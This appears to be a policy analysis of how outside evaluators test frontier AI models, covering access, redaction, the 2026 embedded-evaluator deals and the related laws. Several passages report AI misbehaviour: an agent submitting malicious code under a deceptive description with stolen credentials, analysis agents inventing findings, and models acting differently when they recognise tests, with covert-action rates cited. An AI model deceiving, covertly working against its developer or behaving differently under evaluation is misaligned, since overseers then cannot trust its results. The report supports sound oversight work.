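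The amount of data was also a problem. Many transcripts were several million tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied heavily on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked as much as they could but expected that other errors remained.

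The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that the model often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

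Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, cited the short visits and the reliance on AI agents as reasons not to consider the inquiry complete. The criticism is fair, and the researchers acknowledge both limits. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. More days on site would have helped them check the agents' work, but three people could not have read all the transcripts in any reasonable period.

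OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It let the researchers quote 30 passages of raw chain of thought, compared with over 100 in their private report, so they had to paraphrase others. They say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

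### The companies compared

The table summarises what these companies and their evaluators have made public.

| Company | Evaluators | Timing | Deepest reported access | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, CAISI and others | Before release; two to three weeks at most for o3; six days for the Hugging Face inquiry | Models without safeguards, raw chain of thought, transcripts of an incident | Offered to all evaluators; METR takes only credits | Approval of reports on unreleased models; redaction in the Hugging Face inquiry |
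| Anthropic | METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI | Less than a week for two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5; three weeks for monitoring | Internal models, raw chain of thought, monitoring systems | METR takes only access and credits | Approval of non-public facts in the *Frontier Risk Report* |
| Google | UK AISI and unnamed groups in 2024; METR in 2026 | Several weeks for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Internal models and raw chain of thought | Paid the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro | As for Anthropic |
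| Meta | METR in 2026 | During the one-month *Frontier Risk Report* assessment | Internal models and raw chain of thought | METR takes only access and credits | As for Anthropic |
| xAI | None commissioned, according to its 2025 answer | None before release | Later gave METR access of an unspecified kind | Credits to METR | Not stated |
| Zhipu AI | Unnamed | More than three weeks, by its own account | Safety filters off | Not stated | Several incompatible answers |
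| DeepSeek and Qwen's developer, Alibaba | METR, without the companies' involvement | After release | Public model weights | None | None |

The companies differ least over payment. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results. METR refuses fees, but it used about $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face inquiry. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they are less tempting than a fee. A central fund like the one in the Gujarat trial could replace the credits, but evaluators would still need the developer's permission.

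### Reasons to limit access

Companies most often cite security, intellectual property and cost to justify limiting evaluators' access. Hurel and colleagues used workshops with evaluators, companies and other experts to examine the security risks. They list seven, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. The risk depends on the kind of access, so they propose choosing precautions for each kind, such as a limit on how long access lasts. Their analysis supports granting access with precautions much more than refusing it altogether.

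Evaluators can also reduce these risks themselves. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename and letting only the researchers evaluating that model see its answers. METR also records slips and near-misses and gets security advice from outside experts. These precautions can't remove the risk, as the two security incidents at METR in 2026 showed.

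Protecting intellectual property is the most plausible reason for limiting quotations from a model's chain of thought. A rival could train its own model on another company's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Transformer reported a White House official's claim that China was doing this to American models on an industrial scale. A company might therefore keep thousands of pages of raw reasoning private. A few dozen extra quotations in the Hugging Face report would probably not have helped a rival much, though they might have revealed something specific about the model's training.

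*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the approach of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. The Forum describes using outside assessors "where appropriate", because repeating a company's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. It considers outside assessors particularly valuable when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability.

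A company normally learns how close a model is to that level from its own tests. If weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is, the company will also see less need for an outside evaluator, who might have found the mistake. A company can avoid this by inviting outsiders on a fixed schedule, regardless of its own results.

Companies can reduce the cost of outside evaluation by asking outsiders to review their methods rather than repeat the tests. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model with public weights, because few outsiders had the infrastructure to fine-tune it for the worst misuse. OpenAI made changes based on the reviewers' advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch errors in how the company ran the tests.

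Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that limits on evaluators' access now do more harm because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning during a test to see how reasoning about being tested affected its behaviour. Evaluators who could only send prompts and read answers could not have run this experiment. Removing such reasoning raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

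Reading the chain of thought can also miss evaluation awareness. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found written signs of it 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs in the model's internals 6.5% of the time. A later method found signs in 16% of cases where the model had written none. The figures for unwritten signs depend on how well the methods interpret a model's internals, which is still uncertain. Only people with access to those internals can check the figures, and for a closed model that usually means only the developer.

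Apollo therefore proposes that outside evaluators receive access equivalent to what the developer used in its own tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, since it carries out such evaluations. But the rule has an advantage over a fixed list of requirements, because a company that used a technique to justify releasing its own model can't easily call it unnecessary. Apollo suggests addressing legitimate security concerns by doing sensitive work in isolated environments. A company could still avoid sharing a powerful technique by not using it on its own models, so some minimum standard would be necessary. Apollo's proposed minimum includes fine-tuning and access to the model's internal activity.

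### Refusals and abandoned negotiations

All these comparisons rely on disclosed evaluations. The public rarely hears about it when a company turns an evaluator away or the two can't agree on terms.

Confidentiality rules contribute to this even when nobody is trying to hide a refusal. METR warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because if they said they had no access to one company's new model but declined to answer about another's, listeners could infer that they were testing the second. Declining to answer in both cases protects METR's partners, but it also protects a company that has just refused access. Contracts can have a similar effect. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator that signs it can't freely reveal which requests the company turned down.

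The missing cases could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose half of all new models would do badly in an outside test. If developers agree to a test for 90% of the good models but only 30% of the bad ones, three-quarters of the tested models will do well. The public would get the wrong impression even if every evaluator were honest and every published result correct. The real rates are unknown, and some companies may refuse evaluators for reasons unrelated to how their models would perform.

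An evaluator that wants more access has little reason to complain publicly about a company that might grant it next time. Developers can more easily disclose these cases themselves, as xAI did when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. If every developer had to report, for each release, which evaluators asked for access and what it refused them, outsiders could at least count the refusals.

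## The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down and promised that his company would let independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had agreed terms with outside organisations, so their public promises can be compared with the arrangements that followed.

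### The promises

Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Mowshowitz says Anthropic pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

Neither phrase is precise, since employees don't all see the same things. But unlike an outside evaluator, an employee can usually see sensitive material such as training code, and can usually follow up a puzzling result or ask a colleague about it without first getting approval.

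Anthropic gave a fuller description later in September, when it named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. This would let them check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic admitted it was still working out the details.

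OpenAI set out its own approach on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document listed four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. It centred on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test, and safety cases, which combine such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. It also wanted them to test its safeguards with grey-box access.

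The document said access should let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions and find risks it had missed. It also gave developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Delaying publication for repairs is reasonable when a published flaw would help attackers, but a developer could abuse a delay that had no limit.

Testing claims is easier to organise than giving an assessor unrestricted access, because everyone knows in advance which records matter. It also gives the developer more influence over the result. An assessor who checks only those claims may learn nothing about a problem that none of them covers.

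Other companies' support was less specific. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord with Anthropic and OpenAI, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. A company could keep that agreement without letting outside evaluators work in its offices or talk to its staff.

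### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's terms on 15 October, after difficult negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about any redactions and limits on access.

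Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The six don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

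Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction went too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the contents. Anthropic therefore agreed to publication before knowing the results, which a company expecting to hide bad news would be unlikely to do.

Only METR has these terms, which form the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, had also received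 more limited access and publication rights than METR, although Anthropic had spoken of employee-like access when it introduced Faculty about three weeks earlier.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics expect the same conflicts of interest seen in accounting and think only state regulation would work.

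In May, however, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. If Anthropic had wanted a lenient evaluator, it probably would not have given METR its best access.

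### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a different assessment of Anthropic. It shows how much redaction can remove even when an evaluator has seen a great deal. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, starting before the September pledges. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish calls it separate from the embedded programme in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

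METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

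The unreleased models affected the result. In the safety report for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. With data from newer internal models, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

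METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In a statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence that showed what it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions of this importance.

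METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so other researchers can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is a good one for withholding the details from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a regulator or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality.

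The redactions left in the most alarming conclusion, so they don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. But Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, and news that a company's research has doubled in speed may alarm investors less than regulators. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of the acceleration. If it includes figures that METR had to remove, commercial secrecy will be a less convincing explanation for their removal.

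### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire. The table gives the main terms, with a dash for any that are unconfirmed. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
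| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring, under a preliminary agreement | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | What happens inside models during training |
| Length and personnel | Four months; six people | — | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers; length — |
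| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, test results, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | — | People OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings |
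| Attestation and redaction | Attestation or independent proof for anything employees say; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | — | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Goodfire will publish some findings; other terms — |
| Payment and appeals | — | No payment; appeals — | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs; appeals to executives and a board committee | — |

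Apollo will test four claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

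METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October METR had written that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

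Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of any of the contracts. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to OpenAI's point of contact, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it a full, unredacted report.

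Transluce also says that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and that it can publish results only about released models, although it will examine at least one internal-only model. If it found that OpenAI's tests detect deception well in a released model but badly in a more capable internal one, the committee would learn both results, but the public would learn only the first.

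Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It mainly aims to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and improve training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so Goodfire is unlikely to be desperate for OpenAI's approval. Still, its findings are useful to outsiders mainly as research, since nobody has asked it to judge whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

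### The argument over "employee-like" access

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator who could speak only to approved staff and could not read Slack would have little in common with an ordinary employee.

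Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls all four organisations good choices, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's 12 September statement. To him this suggests that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger promise to the weaker one in the accord, though he hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

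Ahmad replied that OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen them because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

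OpenAI is right that the access is deep and its critics are right that it is narrow, so they are partly talking about different things. In 2025 OpenAI didn't report letting any outside evaluator even fine-tune a model, whereas Apollo will now see training data, code and the rewards that models received during training. Deep access helps an assessor answer a question thoroughly, but narrow access makes the assessor less likely to discover that it was the wrong question. In the announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says it wants assessors to uncover failures it had not anticipated, and narrow access makes that harder.

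Apollo seems to agree with both sides. According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, it has said that truly independent scrutiny needs employee-level access. It also calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

The reply about standards is less persuasive. OpenAI had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, although it covered designing good tests, not working inside a company. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard for evaluators' operating conditions. Anthropic had announced METR's terms a month before OpenAI's agreements. A lack of standards can explain why OpenAI started with a pilot, but not why it promised employee-like access in September, when there were no more standards than in November.

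### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the outside inquiry into that incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

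Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied it. Wang warned that remaining staff would now think it dangerous to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models.

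OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI said it encouraged critical debate, agreed with the letter about monitoring, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

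The accounts overlap more than they seem to. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Both accounts therefore include contact with an outside organisation, but they differ on whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the firings. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the employees shared and what permission they had.

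Some evidence supports each side. Korbak had recently written in public that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company tolerated fairly blunt criticism. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, yet it chose METR as one of its four assessors six weeks later. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI gave him no chance to answer a specific accusation. That is an odd way to treat the person it had appointed to talk to METR, although a company may have legal reasons for saying little when it dismisses someone.

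### What employees can tell an evaluator

The dismissals matter for evaluation whichever account is true, because employees are one of the few sources of evidence that a company's leadership does not fully control. Leadership can choose which documents to hand over more easily than it can choose what several hundred people remember about abandoned tests, arguments before a launch, or a worrying result filed under an uninformative name. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

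An employee's remark is usually more useful as a lead than as proof. An evaluator who learns from a remark that a test took place can ask for records they would not otherwise have requested, and the company then has to produce them or refuse.

Open contact is valuable because the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance whom to ask. Suppose 20 employees know about a failed safety test, and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator who works nearby. The chance that at least one mentions it is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the evaluator can speak to only two of the 20, the chance falls to about 10%. Fear can have a similar effect even when contact is unrestricted. If all 20 can talk to the evaluator but worry about their jobs, so that each has only a 1% chance of mentioning the test, the chance that the evaluator hears about it is 18%.

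OpenAI's agreement with Apollo could also increase this fear because it restricts contact with employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a minor technical point may not mind, but one who thinks a manager has hidden something would have to let the company know about the conversation first, only weeks after OpenAI had dismissed two people who say it objected to their contact with outside organisations.

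Employees can also be wrong. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. An evaluator that repeated every such claim would mislead the public.

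This is the best argument for Apollo's attestation rule, which keeps Apollo from publishing gossip as a finding. But because the rule already controls what Apollo publishes, a company worried about rumours doesn't need to control who talks to Apollo in private.

### Retreat, caution or inexperience

The signs of strategic withholding drawn from the economic models are mixed here. Several of OpenAI's terms would be strange choices for a company that mainly wanted to hide bad results. OpenAI agreed in advance that Apollo would publish two reports, and gave up the right to remove a finding from them simply because it was unfavourable. It also let Transluce give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, so it isn't as independent as a regulator, but the company's executives can't keep Transluce's findings from it.

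Caution or inexperience would explain some of the restrictions well. Six weeks is short, especially over Christmas and New Year, but reasonable for a first attempt. Transluce says it intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access. Approving an assessor's staff is also normal for work on valuable secrets, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security and confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Slack is hard to share selectively because a single channel might mix safety discussions with legal advice, customer data and personnel matters.

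Other terms fit both explanations. OpenAI may have banned Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models to keep competitors from learning about future products, but the ban also covers the models the public knows least about. Anthropic found a less drastic solution in METR's November report, which discusses unreleased models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. OpenAI could allow something similar, perhaps after a delay, and still protect the technical details. Its right to withhold intellectual property from Apollo is also ambiguous. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the same information may be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks.

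The rule about unapproved employees looks more like a strategic retreat than the other terms do. The attestation rule and OpenAI's right to request redactions already limit what Apollo can publish, so this rule adds little protection against damaging publications. It does reduce the risk that an employee will reveal a technical secret to someone who also works with competitors. Anthropic addressed the same worry by putting architecture off limits and separating the METR team from its colleagues, while encouraging employees to talk. OpenAI may also have been thinking about lawsuits, since California sued it the same week it announced the agreements.

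The comparison with Anthropic is not entirely fair to OpenAI. Anthropic gave near-employee access to six people from one organisation, but its other evaluators have narrower terms, closer to those OpenAI agreed to. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas Transluce does not need OpenAI's. Anthropic had also sought significant control over publication until shortly before its announcement, so OpenAI's terms may reflect an earlier stage of the same kind of negotiation. The November agreements also do not show that Altman knew in September that he would offer less than he had promised. He may have made the promise quickly in response to a rival, and his staff may have learned only afterwards how difficult it was to keep.

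OpenAI's promise to deepen access can help distinguish these explanations, because inexperience should matter less with each assessment. If the company wanted time to learn, the list of approved employees should grow and the rule about unapproved ones should loosen once the pilots pass without a leak. Part of this will be visible, because Transluce has agreed to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

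## Laws and standards that limit the developer's choices

No California or federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to admit the evaluators who arrived in autumn 2026, so each company could negotiate its own terms. Lawmakers and evaluators have since adopted or proposed several measures that would prevent developers from negotiating some of those terms. In the table, "left" means the developer still decides, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

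| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Whether to be examined | By whom | How deeply | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; one way to comply with the AI Act | Signatories must seek outside evaluation, with exceptions | Left, if the evaluator is qualified and independent | Access must be appropriate | Mostly left; full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
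| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria for verifiers due May 2027 | Left | State decides who qualifies; developer chooses | Left | Left |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry work due December 2027 | Left | Auditors must register for audits that state law requires | Left | Left |
| California's November recommendations | Not binding | Taken | State licenses verifiers and might assign them | Verifiers get sufficient access | Regulators get unredacted findings |
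| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Taken, once a year | — | — | — |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signatories promise an outside auditor or evaluator | Left | Left | Left |
| AEF-1 standard | Voluntary; a few early users | Left | Conditions on independence | Conditions on access | Conditions on transparency |

### The EU code and appropriate access

The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as a possible source of large-scale harm. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have independent outsiders test such a model. The developer can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The first exception depends on the developer's own comparison of the two models, which weak elicitation could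 distort. Developers that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The code calls for appropriate access but does not specify exactly what evaluators will see. Researchers designed the access levels AL1 to AL3 to match the code's different standards, and cautioned that those standards may change. Until regulators decide what counts as appropriate, a developer can offer black-box access and argue that it is appropriate for the model being evaluated.

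### California's auditor laws and the November report

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets the state certify independent verification organisations, expert bodies that review AI models for safety risks.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and one for going well beyond it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change and noted that the amended bill also made clear that developers don't have to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. BSA still considered a California-only framework premature.

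AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same month, creates a registry of AI auditors. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an earlier version would have required auditors to enrol, tell the state about their methods, follow accepted industry practice and give the company a report. These duties would have applied only to a "covered audit", meaning one required by another state law. If the final law works the same way, a developer that commissions a voluntary audit can still hire an unregistered auditor.

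Newsom then set deadlines in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. The agency must also complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asks for advice on whether to make large developers host verification organisations on site, and whether outsiders should verify the safety documents these developers already have to file.

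The resulting report appeared in November. The agency, advised by four outside experts, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning these organisations to developers itself.

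UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the licensed organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings. That would address one problem with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which the company removed much of the most informative evidence. The public might still not see such evidence, but a regulator could check whether it supported the conclusion.

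None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom. In the statement CalMatters quotes, Becerra promises to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers but doesn't mention compulsory audits. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

### Illinois and the White House accord

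Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. A yearly requirement would stop a developer from delaying an audit until it had good results to show. A developer can still prepare for an audit if it knows the date, which is the reason for keeping audit schedules private.

A year is also a long time in AI development. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its best model within months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. They also recommend periodic audits of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the parts that change daily.

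At the federal level, companies have made promises, but Congress has not passed a testing law. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company can keep this promise by working with a single outside body that it chooses itself.

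The accord may still have some effect, because a company that has promised an outside assessment will find it harder to explain not having one. But it gives a company no reason to exceed the minimum, and OpenAI has already cited it to support a programme narrower than the one Altman promised.

A bill called the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it in September.

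### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have also tried to agree on the terms they should accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, maintains a standard called AEF-1, which covers the conditions under which evaluators work, not how models perform. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early users.

A shared standard helps evaluators negotiate. Without one, a developer can turn down an evaluator that insists on publishing and hire another that doesn't. If all evaluators insist on the same minimum, the developer has to accept it or go without an evaluator. This works only while no credible evaluator accepts less, and it doesn't constrain a developer that is content to go without an evaluator.

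Six days after the September pledges, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, under at least five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
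2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can go directly to the company's board. The company may redact findings only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
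5. They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The companies' arrangements meet some of these conditions but not others. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to meeting the fifth. Accenture would fail the first because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. OpenAI meets the second fairly well because it uses four specialist organisations, but it doesn't meet the fifth because its assessors can't talk freely to staff.

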